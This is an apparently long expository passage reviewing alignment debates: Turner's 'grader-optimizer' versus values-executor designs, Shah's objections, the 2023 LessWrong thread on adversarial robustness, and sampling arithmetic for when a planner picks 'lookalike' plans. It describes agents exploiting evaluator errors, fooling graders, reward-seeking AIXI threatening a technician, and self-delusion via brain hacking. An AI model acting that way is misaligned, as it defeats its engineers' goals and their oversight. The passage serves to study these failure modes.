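The four steps don't depend on diamonds. An agent that wanted paperclips would have the same reason to avoid being fooled about paperclips, and Turner expected reflective agents with all sorts of goals to behave this way. He therefore thought leaving reflection out of Yudkowsky's diamond puzzle might have removed the solution.

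Turner accepted that a reflective agent can still make mistakes. For example, if he is grumpy while considering one of three research directions, he may wrongly drop it. A commenter, tailcalled, suggested a more serious case in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more diligent, asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that value-child ran into the error through ignorance, whereas evaluation-child looks for errors on purpose.

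Parts of an agent might also mislead one another. The part that wants luxury could suggest buying a gold laptop and stress how much the purchase would help the economy, to win over the altruistic part. Turner compared this to motivated reasoning in people. He expected a smart enough agent to outgrow it once its values reached some agreement, but he did not show how they would reach it.

Turner considered another objection, which he wrote in the voice of the AI researcher Nate Soares, that becoming smarter looks a lot like considering more options and so should bring the optimizer's curse back. He replied that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smarter" in a way that deludes it, and will refuse if it can foresee that result. This requires the agent to recognize a misleading way of thinking before trying it.

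### One round of planning

Turner sketched a planner of this kind in pseudocode, which he said left a lot out. The agent has a world model that proposes changes to a plan and predicts what a plan would lead to. It also has a diamond value, which takes the predicted consequences and returns a number. With some invented figures, one round goes like this:

1. The agent starts from a plan to do nothing. It predicts no new diamonds, so the score to beat is zero.
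2. The world model proposes five changes: tidy the workshop, buy a press and squeeze graphite in it, lease a mine, commission the most convincing diamond-making plan that money can buy, and repaint the vault.
3. The agent takes them in order. Tidying the workshop would produce no diamonds, so it moves on. The press would produce 400, so it adds the press to its plan.
4. It stops there, although the mine might have produced 900. The score to beat is now 400, and the world model proposes five changes to the new plan.

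When the agent can find no further improvement, it carries out the plan. The plan may itself consist of thinking, such as running a different kind of search for better ways to synthesize diamonds. (This account follows the comments in the code. The code itself has slips, for instance predicting the consequences of the old plan where it should use the changed one.)

If the agent later reconsiders commissioning a convincing plan, it rejects the idea because its world model predicts no additional diamonds. It uses the same comparison for repainting the vault, with no separate check for deception. If the world model wrongly predicted that the convincing plan would produce diamonds, the agent would commission it.

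Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented at length on the posts, was surprised by the code. It looked to him like an ordinary planner that keeps making changes to raise a score, and he asked why it did not count as a grader-optimizer. Turner answered that improving a plan locally is very different from looking for the highest-scoring plan there is. He compared it to gradient descent, which lowers a network's measured error a little at each step rather than picking the network with the lowest error out of all possible networks.

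When Shah asked what would turn the code into a grader-optimizer, Turner's first answer was to change what the agent uses its world model to predict. Turner's planner predicts how many diamonds there will be, while a grader-optimizer predicts what number its diamond evaluator will output. A grader-optimizer would therefore accept the persuasive plan if it predicted that the plan would mislead the evaluator into giving it a high number.

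Turner later added that the proposals would differ as well. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman rate plans differently, and they also think of different plans, because they have spent years pursuing different things. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for high evaluations would have learned to propose studying the evaluator, which an agent rewarded for diamonds would rarely think of.

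Shah accepted much of this but did not see how it changed the conclusion. He argued that both planners rely on either the world model or the evaluator to detect a trick. If the evaluator could also examine the plan and gave low scores to plans that would lead to its being tricked, asking for its output might work. And if the important difference came from what training had rewarded, Turner needed to compare how the two agents were trained, but his posts mostly compared the finished agents. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition of a grader-optimizer and had been relying on examples.

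### The agent's standard and the engineers'

The pseudocode has no step where the agent would reject diamond lookalikes. If the world model generates a plan for a factory that makes 50,000 of them, and the diamond value counts each one as a diamond, the agent will adopt the plan.

Byrnes made this objection in general form. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds as he understands them, and he builds an agent that values diamonds as the agent understands them. If the two ideas differ, the agent may do something that it sees as a clever new way to make diamonds and the programmer sees as exploiting a loophole. If the agent instead serves an evaluator, the evaluator's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's, with much the same result. Byrnes thought Turner's design seemed free of conflict only because Turner had left out the programmer.

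A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. As before, let S be a plan's score and V the number of real diamonds it would yield. Let A be what the plan would be worth by the agent's own standard, if the agent knew exactly how things would turn out. (Turner would resist treating values as numbers, but a rough idea of A is enough here.) Then

S − V = (S − A) + (A − V).

S − A is the agent's mistake about its own goal, and A − V is the gap between its goal and the engineers' goal. Here are three plans, again with invented figures for the persuasive one:

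| Plan | Score S | Worth to the agent A | Real diamonds V | Agent's own mistake | Gap between goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuasive plan, once the agent has read it | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Lookalike plan | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

Following the persuasive plan would be a mistake by the agent's own standard, so Turner's four steps give the agent a reason to avoid that plan but not the lookalike plan.

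Turner had already answered a similar objection in a discussion of a draft. Someone said that, from the human's point of view, an agent with slightly wrong values is searching for places where its values and the human's differ. Turner replied that even if this were true, it would not be the optimizer's curse, and he doubted that it was true in general. For example, if his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for drinks that he would dislike. He accepted that an agent that valued only paperclips would regularly choose plans that were terrible for people, but he thought this was mainly because it would take power and resources from them.

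Although the mocha example is right about the child's motives, an agent can end up at a point of disagreement without looking for one. In the lookalike example, it only has to look for the cheapest way to make things it values, which happens to be one the engineers would reject. A child who likes mocha does little harm because the difference is small and the parent can still have a latte. But if the agent controls the whole budget and lookalikes are fifty times cheaper, the engineers get no diamonds.

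After Byrnes and Turner talked further, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added a note clarifying that an agent that merely uses an evaluator is not a grader-optimizer. This cleared up a misunderstanding but did not address the gap between the agent's goal and the engineers' goal.

### A reflective agent that makes fakes

The term "Liemond", meaning a fake diamond, comes from a 2023 forum thread on the question *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* Replying to Turner's four steps, one participant described an agent that values both diamonds and cheap fakes and has three options: simulating other superintelligences that might be malicious, researching how to make diamonds, or researching how to make fakes. The agent is reflective, so it rules out the simulation because the simulated minds might hack it.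 It then notices that fakes are cheaper and starts researching those. The participant called avoiding the simulation "a minor victory", since the main problem is to get the agent to choose diamonds over fakes.

Another participant defended Turner's position by asking why the agent would think of making fakes at all. Training rewarded the agent for thinking about diamonds and about methods that had produced them. It never rewarded thoughts about the process that produces fakes, which is presumably different because it takes fewer resources, so the agent has no particular reason to think about that process. The defender accepted that an agent could direct its efforts at the flaws in its values, but he objected to the claim that it will, because its efforts could go in many other directions.

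The critic replied that the world after training will differ from the world during training. Perhaps only one kind of fake was possible in training, and the agent learned not to make it. When a new kind becomes possible, trying to make it will be an obvious idea for an agent looking for high-value outcomes.

They also disagreed about what training would do to a habit of trying odd tricks. In the critic's example, about once every hundred training steps the agent finds a trick that fools its learned values. The trick works for some fifty steps, until human corrections change the values so that it no longer does. The corrections never penalize the habit of trying tricks, so the next trick reinforces the habit again and it may survive. The defender answered that this habit gains no strength overall, while the habits that build diamonds keep getting stronger, so the habit of trying tricks has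 less and less influence on what the agent does.

Neither of them had experimental evidence. Much depends on how many proposals the agent considers. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is a workable lookalike plan. An agent that considers 5,000 proposals has about a 39% chance of meeting one, and an agent that considers 50,000 has a chance of over 99%. Meeting one is enough, because Turner's planner accepts any large improvement it examines, and it correctly predicts that the plan would produce 50,000 things it values. The defender's argument works best for an agent that sticks to familiar methods and is much weaker for one whose job is to find new and cheaper ones.

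### Errors in an agent without reflection

Shah's longest exchange was with another commenter who defended Turner. Shah's general worry was that any useful AI system will choose its plans very selectively, so every alignment proposal has to explain why it would select for good outcomes and not for something slightly different. Turner had described what goes wrong if an agent tricks its evaluator, but had not compared this with what goes wrong if engineers instil the wrong values. Shah imagined an "almost-value-child" who values doing difficult things that require hard work, and so signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

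Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Shah agreed, but said that evaluators don't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit their errors. He was worried about engineers rewarding the wrong thing, not about a missing rule or two. They might reward an agent for showing them pictures of diamonds that they mistook for real diamonds. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

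The defender thought this confused how an agent thinks with how engineers get it to think that way. Engineers can fail to produce the agent they want under either design. But he argued that grader-optimization has a further fault even when they succeed, because the agent works against itself, with one part trying to trick the evaluator and the evaluator trying not to be tricked. He believed that even an agent with bad goals would abandon this arrangement if it thought about it.

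Shah answered with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every program that might be generating what it observes and gives more weight to shorter ones. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. It would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Its reward is a number it receives from outside, and it pursues nothing else.

Suppose a technician counts diamonds and types in the total as AIXI's reward. If AIXI could get a higher number by threatening the technician, it would have no reason to regard this as a mistake. The engineers would object because they wanted diamonds, but AIXI's only aim was the number. In the algebra above, its own standard A is the number it pursues, so giving up its pursuit of reward would not help it by that standard. Shah called it a "type error" to speak of errors in the evaluator or values of an agent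 that has no thoughts about whether they are right.

The defender conceded the point: "I claimed too much there." He had been picturing an evaluator that predicts what a plan will lead to and then scores the prediction. Such an evaluator can be wrong by the agent's own standards, because it can predict the wrong consequences.

Other commenters tried to say what an agent's evaluator could be wrong about. Vivek Hebbar suggested that an agent is loyal to some ideal measure of value, which its evaluator only approximates. The evaluator would then give a low rating to the plan of searching very widely for whatever it rates highest, because it predicts that such a search would find the evaluator's own mistakes. Turner rejected the ideal measure, at least for people, who he thought had only many small influences on their decisions. Another commenter proposed comparing an agent's judgement before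 an event with its judgement afterwards. Suppose, for example, that a man lets a friend persuade him that he will like coffee, then drinks some and finds it disgusting. His first judgement was wrong by the standard of his second, and this explanation doesn't require an ideal measure.

### Reflection in a grader-optimizer

Shah then considered agents that do reflect. Suppose an agent that values diamonds finds a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. With so many factories, even a saving of 0.001% is enormous. The agent has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so it spends time thinking through its concept of a diamond. Shah said one could also describe this agent as searching for errors in its own concept while working to protect it against that search. He asked how this differed from the conflict that Turner saw in grader-optimization.

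The defender replied that all of this agent's thinking serves its wish for diamonds, including its reflection on its own reasoning. It might look for savings that don't involve purity. It might refuse to relax its standard because it foresees that small changes would eventually fill the universe with things it now considers clearly not diamonds. Or it might accept 99.9% purity only after finding a way to commit to never going lower. It can still make mistakes, but no part of it is trying to cause them. He guessed, with low confidence, that it would end up tolerating roughly the level of impurity it was used to when it first formed its concept of a diamond.

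Shah answered that a reflective grader-optimizer would be just as careful. His example was Bill, a character from Turner's posts who wants only to *believe* that he has real diamonds and studies neuroscience to delude himself better. Bill might worry that if he put electrodes in his brain, the person who enjoyed the belief would no longer be him, so he would do a lot of research first. Shah saw nothing incoherent in this, since Bill seems mistaken only to someone who thinks he ought to want diamonds.

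The defender thought Bill's caution was of a different kind. An agent might have an evaluator that predicts a plan's outcome and then scores that outcome. If the agent wants the real outcome to deserve a high score, reflection will help it avoid plans that cause false predictions, but then it isn't a grader-optimizer. If it wants the evaluator to give the *plan* a high score, a false prediction that scores well is just as good as a real success. Such an agent would use its self-knowledge to study how the evaluator makes predictions and exploit that process as fully as possible.

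Shah replied that if the definition excluded agents that try to avoid errors in their evaluators, his earlier point about AIXI applied. The two men were to some extent describing different kinds of protection. Bill wants his evaluator's approval, so he has good reason to keep the evaluator from being destroyed or replaced, but no reason to keep it from being wrong about diamonds. How Bill uses self-knowledge depends on what he wants, as it does for the agent that wants diamonds.

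The defender also compared a grader-optimizer to a program that inspects another program's code for ways to crash it. The designer of such a system should expect it to do this even if everything goes as intended. Shah replied that the designer of a values-executor with slightly wrong values should likewise expect it to inspect people for opportunities to deceive them or take their resources. He was concerned with what happened in the world, not with what the agent cared about as such, so he asked for a story in which a grader-optimizer causes a disaster and no similar story exists for a values-executor. For example, a grader-optimizer might hack its brain to feel that it has diamonds, but a values-executor might do the same if training had taught it to value the sight of diamonds. The defender responded with a fuller account of his general model but gave no such story.

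### Two problems or one

The defender's model starts from the question of what an agent's decisions depend on. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that has learned to reach the coin may be pursuing the coin itself or only the right-hand end of the level. Both kinds of agent behave the same way until someone moves the coin, so engineers need an agent that makes its decisions for the right reason.

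He argued that with a values-executor, this is all they need. If the agent's decisions really depend on how many diamonds it will produce, it will work out how to judge plans well and how to keep others from fooling it. With a grader-optimizer, they have to make the agent's decisions depend on the evaluator's output, and they also need an evaluator that can withstand anything the agent can imagine. He thought an agent could probably learn "diamond" about as easily as "what the evaluator would say", so making the evaluator robust was extra work with no offsetting benefit.

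Shah accepted that this would normally be a good reason to prefer values-executors. But he thought both difficulties came from the same problem, accurately judging the plans that an AI system produces. Suppose an agent in training puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. If the engineers can't tell, they will reward it and produce an agent that values pictures. If a grader-optimizer plays the same trick later, it will succeed for the same reason. Engineers who could reliably detect such tricks could build either kind of agent safely.

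He called this a loose argument and named a possible gap in it. An 80% solution might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader-optimizer might need one better than 99%. This gap is important because whoever judges an agent during training may only have to judge a fairly weak one, whereas a grader-optimizer's evaluator has to keep up with the agent for as long as it runs.

In a separate comment, Shah argued that values-executors also become riskier as they become smarter. If people could edit their own brains, several would probably destroy themselves through carelessness. To avoid this, an agent has to think ahead about which changes might alter its values. A good evaluator would do the same, and would refuse to approve a plan that made the agent much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. Shah also had in mind an evaluator that could examine all the reasoning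 behind a plan, and perhaps the agent's whole training history, whereas Turner had mostly imagined one that saw only the finished plan.

Turner tried to summarize what he and Shah still disagreed about by guessing how hard each of them thought the various steps were:

| Step | Turner | Shah, as Turner guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a grader-optimizer as designed | very, very hard | hard |
| Producing a values-executor as designed | moderate to hard | hard |
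| Getting good results from that grader-optimizer | extremely hard | very hard |
| Getting good results from that values-executor | hard | hard |

Turner also believed he and Shah now agreed on which agents were grader-optimizers: his pseudocode was not one, and an agent that seeks its overseer's approval was. He thought this settled a good part of the dispute. Shah did not think they agreed, because he still couldn't tell which agents counted. He had no concept that excluded the pseudocode but included approval-seeking agents and the other designs Turner wanted people to give up.

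The defender accepted that there was a deeper problem, but described it as understanding the internal reasons for an AI system's decisions. Engineers who could do that might see that a plan scored well only because the agent had found a way to fool the evaluator, even if the plan was too complicated for them to follow. Shah accepted this as one way of judging plans accurately. When he asked, the defender now agreed that it was not obvious which design was more promising.

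The defender still leaned towards values-executors. He argued that even if people understood a grader-optimizer's reasoning very well, it would be safe only while they kept a restraint on it that it did not want. He would rather use that understanding to make the agent want the right thing. Shah's main reservation was that people often don't know what they want an agent to want. They may only know a process they would like it to follow, such as helping them with philosophy until they can decide. An evaluator can express uncertainty about whether diamonds or sapphires are better and give its highest score to a plan that helps resolve it. For tasks like these, Shah expected some third design to be best, but between the two he preferred grader-optimizers.

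## 2023: whether an agent that only picks the best-scoring plan could work

Turner and Shah had compared two kinds of agent without settling whether an agent's planning would attack its own values. In *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?*, DragonGod (2023) put that question to LessWrong readers on 9 February. The two people who disagreed about fake diamonds in that thread also disagreed about this. One, here called the objector, thought that planning is a search for flaws in whatever scores the plans. The other, the defender, replied that searching all possible plans is infeasible and would be a bad way to plan even if it were feasible.

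### Where the attack would come from

DragonGod understood why ChatGPT's restrictions had to withstand attack, since some of its 100 million users were trying to get around them. Competition among several AI systems could create similar pressure. But many researchers expected a single system to pull ahead, and DragonGod couldn't see who would then attack that system's values. If the system itself tried to break them, its designers would already have made a serious mistake, so it seemed wrong to DragonGod to start by imagining such a system.

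The objector answered that the attack comes from the planner. An agent might have a world model, an action network that suggests actions worth trying, and a value network that scores the outcomes. The agent tries many sequences of actions in its world model, spending more time on the promising ones, and then takes the action with the best-scoring outcome. If the value network overrates some odd outcome, this process will tend to find it, because it searches for outcomes that score well.

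The objector could not think of a design that might far exceed human abilities without doing this, and invited others to name one. The language models of early 2023 seemed exempt because they had no planner. Gato, a system that had learned to predict people's actions, also seemed exempt, but the objector expected it to have trouble doing better than people.

The defender thought the objector wrongly treated the planner as an agent in its own right. On the defender's view, a planner is a tool the agent uses for particular goals, such as finding a route to a bar or getting a promotion. The agent can reject the answer if it seems too strange or extreme. The planner would look for flaws in the value network only if the agent asked it for the highest possible score, which the agent has no particular reason to do.

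But the objector thought things could go wrong in the part of the agent that decides what to ask for. The planner might work faithfully on "earn money by doing tasks", while the part that sets the goals produces "print a lot of counterfeit money". The objector also gave a human example. Someone who cares about saving lives might help people freeze their heads, hoping that a computer will one day run their minds, because she thinks the simulated people would count as alive. Her concern for others came from evolution, but this is a bizarre result in evolutionary terms, since simulated people have no genes. Her ability to choose what to think about doesn't stop her from having this idea.

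### Choosing among all possible plans

By this point the two were often picturing different agents, so the objector gave names to some specific designs. *ThermodynamicBot* has a world model that covers whole histories, meaning complete courses of events that include the agent's own action. Each history h has a score U(h). The agent draws one history at random with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

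where the sum runs over all histories h′, and then takes the action that occurs in the history it drew. T is a positive number that works like temperature in physics. When T is close to zero, the agent nearly always picks the highest-scoring history, and when T is large, it chooses almost at random.

Suppose there are only three histories. Two are honest and score 1 and 2, and the third, the lookalike plan, scores 10. At T = 1, their weights are about 2.7, 7.4 and 22,026, so the agent picks the lookalike plan 99.95% of the time. It scores five times as much as the better honest plan, but the agent is about 3,000 times as likely to choose it. Raising T to 10 lowers the lookalike's share to 54%, but the agent then picks the worse honest plan almost as often as the better one.

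Honest plans get some protection from outnumbering lookalike plans. At T = 1, if a million honest plans score 2 each and a single lookalike scores 10, the agent picks the lookalike only 0.3% of the time. If the lookalike scores 20, the agent picks it 98.5% of the time. With N equally good honest plans for every lookalike, the agent will usually pick a lookalike once the difference in score is larger than T × ln N. The natural logarithm of a billion is only about 21, so a lookalike outnumbered a billion to one needs a lead of only about 21T. In the diamond example, where the honest plan scores 1,000 and the lookalike 50,000, the agent would still pick the lookalike about two times in three even with T = 1,000 and a billion trillion honest plans.

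The defender agreed that ThermodynamicBot's values would have to withstand every possible plan, but thought nobody should expect a capable agent to work this way. There are far too many histories to score, and the agent can't sample them in proportion to their scores without scoring them first. Even if it could, it would consider the plans most likely to mislead it.

To support this, the defender quoted a comment by Turner, who thought someone had it backwards in claiming that an AI system that doesn't look for the maximum would lose a fair contest to one that does. A system that searches everything has to put effort into the search, and then more into making its own judgement robust enough not to be misled by the plans it finds. A system that stays away from misleading plans avoids both tasks.

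The objection about feasibility was too broad. In some world models, a method called belief propagation can do the whole calculation quickly. Suppose a plan has 30 steps with 10 options at each, which makes 10³⁰ possible plans, and its total score is the sum of scores for pairs of neighbouring steps. For each option at the second-to-last step, the agent adds up the weights of the ten ways to finish. It then uses those ten totals to do the same for the step before, and so on back to the start. This takes about 29 × 10 × 10 = 2,900 multiplications and gives exactly the same probabilities as adding up all 10³⁰ plans one by one.

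The method is exact if the diagram of what affects what has no loops. Few real situations meet that condition, so the example refutes the claim that such a search is always infeasible but doesn't show that anyone could run one on the real world. For more complicated situations, the objector suggested a neural network that approximates the calculation. Better training would presumably make the network better at finding misleading plans as well as good ones.

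Belief propagation also gives no protection, because in effect it considers every plan. The objector could not think of a way to make it skip the harmful ones. If designers already knew which plans to exclude, they would be halfway to solving alignment. If an agent skips plans just to save time, nothing ensures that it skips the harmful ones. An agent that ignores 99% of plans regardless of merit also ignores 99% of the honest ones, so the proportion of harmful plans among those it considers stays the same.

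### Choosing among likely plans

The defender's best answer was that a capable agent has learned from experience which kinds of plan are worth considering, and its plan generator mostly proposes those, so it doesn't skip plans at random.

Image generators offer a comparison. Suppose a classifier scores how much an image looks like a face, but gives enormous scores to some patterns of noise. Drawing from all possible images the way ThermodynamicBot draws histories would probably produce noise. The defender bet that if someone instead drew 10,000 images from a generator that had learned to produce natural-looking faces, the five with the highest scores would all be faces. The objector agreed, but neither ran the test.

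The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the agent's plan generator proposes a lookalike plan once in a billion draws. The agent draws 10,000 plans and blindly picks the one with the highest score. The best-scoring plan can't be a lookalike unless the generator proposed one, and the chance of that is at most

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000.

This holds however high the lookalike scores. For ThermodynamicBot, a higher score makes up for a plan's rarity, but here a plan the generator never produces gains nothing from its score. The limit works like a quantilizer's, except that it depends on what the generator has learned rather than on a base distribution that people chose for its safety.

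The objector described the same limit in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. Picking the best of 10,000 plans uses about 13 bits of selection, and reaching a one-in-a-billion plan takes about 30. An agent that stays well under 30 bits is fairly safe. The objector conceded that the threshold might be so high in practice that staying below it would be good enough.

A narrower search may reduce the quality of the chosen plan surprisingly little. If the value of honest plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 is on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a billion about 6.1. The agent would have to consider 100,000 times as many plans to gain those 2.2 standard deviations. A better generator would raise the average quality of the plans, so the agent could search even less.

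However, some jobs depend on rare ideas. The objector's example was Nikola Tesla, who had no three-phase motor in his picture of the world until he worked out the idea from what he knew about electricity and magnetism. To come up with inventions like that, an agent needs a plan generator that produces some plans unlike anything it has seen, and some of those may be lookalike plans.

### How this protection can fail

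An agent that runs for a long time makes many draws even if it makes few per decision, so engineers who judge it by a single decision would miss how the risk of choosing a lookalike plan builds up. At 10,000 draws per decision and 1,000 decisions a day, the agent above would make a billion draws in 100 days. By then, there would be about a 63% chance that it had considered a lookalike plan, which it would have carried out if that plan scored higher than its rivals.

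The rate of one in a billion can also change. Suppose a new kind of lookalike becomes possible after training, and the generator proposes it once in 10,000 draws because the method resembles ordinary diamond-making. The chance that a lookalike turns up in a single decision is then about 63%. Even a careful measurement of the old rate would not have revealed this.

The generator may also have learned from the evaluator's scores. Some common training methods push a generator towards high scores while keeping it close to its original behavior. In an idealized version, training multiplies the frequency of each plan by exp(U/T), then rescales the frequencies to add up to one. This is ThermodynamicBot's formula, with the generator's original frequencies as the starting point.

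Suppose honest plans score 2, lookalike plans score 10, and the generator originally proposed one lookalike in a billion draws:

| Strength of training | Lookalikes among the generator's proposals | Chance that 10,000 draws include one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| T = 1 | about 3 in a million | about 3% |
| T = 0.5 | about 9 in a thousand | almost certain |

With T = 0.5, the generator has learned the evaluator's mistake so thoroughly that the agent would encounter it in a few hundred draws.

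The table assumes that training reaches its mathematical limit, but real training responds mainly to plans that the agent tries. If the agent tries a million plans and one in a billion is a lookalike, the chance that training will ever reward a lookalike is only about one in a thousand. This fits the defender's earlier point that training never rewarded the agent for pursuing fakes.

The objector expected the agent to generalize anyway. An agent that can think of opening a restaurant, working as a programmer or running a print shop can also think of printing banknotes, which is quite similar to running a print shop. The defender agreed that the agent could think of this but doubted that it would want to print them. The defender also found it odd that the agent's planner would understand counterfeiting while its value network failed to recognize it, since both learn from the same information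 about the world. That is a fair point, but a value network can have the relevant information and still use it badly. If its training included no counterfeits, the network never learned to give them a low score.

The defender also thought the agent's habits would correct themselves. An agent that asks jewellers for diamonds, or reads about how diamonds form, mostly comes across real ones, so real diamonds take up a growing share of its thoughts. The objector thought this described an unimaginative agent, and that a clever one would eventually notice the cheaper fakes. The sums above suggest that how often it notices them matters most, since rates of one in a billion and one in 10,000 lead to very different agents.

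*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* offers some outside support for worrying about generators that learn from an evaluator. Its authors rated popular alignment methods by how able and how motivated the main AI system would be to exploit a helper system that engineers use to align it. They judged many methods to be at high risk and none to be free of risk. They rated methods that train a system to imitate examples at only low to medium risk. They describe these ratings as subjective.

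### Learning from rewards or from a critic

The other two designs in the thread don't search all possible plans either. *PolicyGradientBot* is a single large network that takes in observations and outputs predictions and actions. Some of its actions can be mental, such as imagining how a plan would turn out. When it receives a reward, training makes the preceding actions more likely.

This method doesn't identify which actions earned the reward. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and finds a diamond in the evening. Training strengthens all 1,000, including those that only took it in circles. Useful actions stand out only after many days, so the agent learns slowly. The objector doubted that this method alone would ever produce a very capable agent. The defender replied that closely related methods had done some impressive things, and that the argument didn't depend on a particular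 training method.

*ActorCriticBot* learns faster because it has a second network, the critic, that estimates how well things are going. If the estimate rises when the agent enters a mine but stays the same when it walks in circles, training can reinforce only entering the mine. But more detailed feedback also gives the agent more information about the critic's mistakes, such as its tendency to overrate blue diamonds, described earlier.

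The two participants disagreed about what such an actor would contain after training. The defender expected it to respond to features of its situation that had preceded success, such as whether it was making progress on its task, rather than calculate the critic's score for each plan and choose the highest. The objector expected it to contain many parts that roughly predict the critic's score, because training had rewarded the actor according to that score. Perfect training would make the actor choose whatever the critic scores highest, so the objector asked which imperfection would make ActorCriticBot safe when an imperfect ThermodynamicBot is dangerous.

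Whether such an agent could work depends partly on two quantities in the sampling calculation: how often the actor proposes a plan that exploits the critic's mistakes, and how many proposals it considers. An actor that has never come near such a plan and considers only a few options at a time is very different from ThermodynamicBot, but the difference shrinks as training and search increase. The name of the design doesn't indicate how much it has shrunk in a particular agent.

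Another participant pointed out that strong selection for a score doesn't always produce an agent that pursues the score. The language model GPT-3 was trained very hard to predict text accurately, but it shows no sign of trying to make its own predictions easier. If someone asked it to choose its own training material, it would not default to the most predictable text. This supports the defender's view that a trained system need not pursue the score it was trained on. But GPT-3 was not choosing among plans, so the example doesn't show whether a system that plans would inherit the errors in its evaluator.

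### Working without being robust

The 2023 discussion gives fairly little support to the claim that an agent needs reflection to work. The defender's argument about feasibility applies to an agent that searches every possible plan. An agent could instead draw 10,000 plans from a learned generator and pick the best-scoring one without reflecting on its reasoning. That design is feasible, and Go programs already play very well by combining learned proposals with learned evaluations.

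The defender, like Turner, usually described the narrower search as something a reflective agent would choose. Reflection may be a good way to narrow a search, but the limit of one in 100,000 comes from the generator's habits and the number of draws. It would be the same for an agent that did not know why it proposed its plans. Reflection would help if it let the agent notice that the old habits no longer suited new conditions, or that its search had grown too wide.

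An agent that works can still be easy to defeat. In 2020, the AI researcher Stephen Casper proposed the *Achilles Heel hypothesis*, that even a superintelligent system may have stable delusions about how to make decisions, which lead it to act irrationally in adversarial settings. His candidates for these delusions come from puzzles in decision theory, such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor offers the agent an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An agent that reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the boxes will take both, and will usually leave with $1,000.

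Philosophers disagree about whether taking both boxes is a mistake. But someone who knows how the agent decides can arrange situations in which it does badly. The agent might run factories or design rockets for years without meeting such a situation. If the hypothesis is right, success at ordinary work is poor evidence that a system can withstand an adversary, even if the system is far more intelligent than people. Casper argued for the hypothesis mainly from thought experiments, since nobody had a superintelligent system to test.

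The hypothesis is about attacks from outside, whereas the objector worried about the agent's own search. An agent could be safe from only one of these. ThermodynamicBot would exploit a flaw in its own values even if no other agent existed. A diamond-making agent with a very cautious plan generator might never propose a lookalike plan itself, but still adopt one that a salesman offered it.

One participant in the thread suggested that people often need only a weaker kind of robustness, in which selecting harder for high scores still produces correspondingly more of what they value. An agent that meets this requirement can make some fakes as long as it also makes more and more diamonds. The same participant noted that if diamonds and fakes compete for the same limited resources, more of one means less of the other, and the weaker requirement may turn into the stronger one. They do compete in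 the diamond example, where both come out of the same monthly budget.

### Certified invariance

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay on a personal website, sides with the objector. It argues that robustness is necessary for alignment, though not sufficient, because a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be the adversary. It also argues that engineers are unlikely to build a general AI system that won't outsmart everybody if they can't build a narrow one that a clever person can't trick. This reasoning is sound for an agent like ThermodynamicBot, which searches for the flaws in its values, but for an agent that rarely proposes harmful plans, it assumes the point that the two sides disputed in 2023.

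If robustness is necessary, engineers might try to prove it instead of relying on the agent's judgement. A policy is *invariant* to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect what the policy does. The invariance is *certified* if engineers can prove that it holds for every change in some defined set. Such a proof covers the inputs a clever attacker would find as well as ordinary ones. The policy could be unreflective, so a proof that covered enough changes would refute the claim that robustness requires reflection.

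Engineers can already certify image classifiers in this way, for small changes. In a method called randomized smoothing, they add random noise to a photograph many times and let the classifier vote on the noisy copies. Suppose the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies, more than half, come out as "diamond". Then no change to the photograph smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

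can overturn the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. (Engineers estimate p from a sample, so in practice they get high confidence and not complete certainty.)

This would stop a forger who alters a few pixels. It would do much less against a factory that makes lookalikes, because a new kind of stone isn't a small change to a photograph of an old one. To certify the agent's planning, engineers would have to describe in advance the changes that the agent might meet or bring about, and those are largely the changes they failed to think of when they trained it.

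A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the policy's answer is right, only that it stays the same. An agent that counts every lookalike as a diamond, in any light and from any angle, is perfectly invariant. Stronger invariance can make this worse, because if the photographs of a diamond and a lookalike differ by less than 1.16, a certificate for the diamond's photograph guarantees that the agent will accept the lookalike too.

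## Human reasoning as the working example, and how far it goes

Nobody could certify a human being in this way. People fall for scams and optical illusions, and someone who studied a person long enough could probably find an argument that would persuade them to do something terrible. Yet most people keep raising their children, doing their jobs and caring about roughly what they cared about last year. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who helped develop shard theory, took this as proof that an agent can behave well even if some inputs would break its values.

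### The argument from human beings

Pope argued in the 2023 thread on adversarial robustness that people manage because they don't look for extreme overestimates in their own thinking. They know, or should know, that they are fallible, so they try to avoid situations that could make them act against their better judgement.

He asked readers to imagine a genie who gives them a 30,000-word book, perfectly designed to convince them that it contains the solution to AI alignment. Anyone who read it would presumably be convinced. But a person can work out beforehand that being convinced would be no evidence that the solution is right, and decide not to read it. Another forum discussion describes a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel better than any meditation. He may still refuse them, because he foresees that they would make him care about the drug instead of seeing other people smile.

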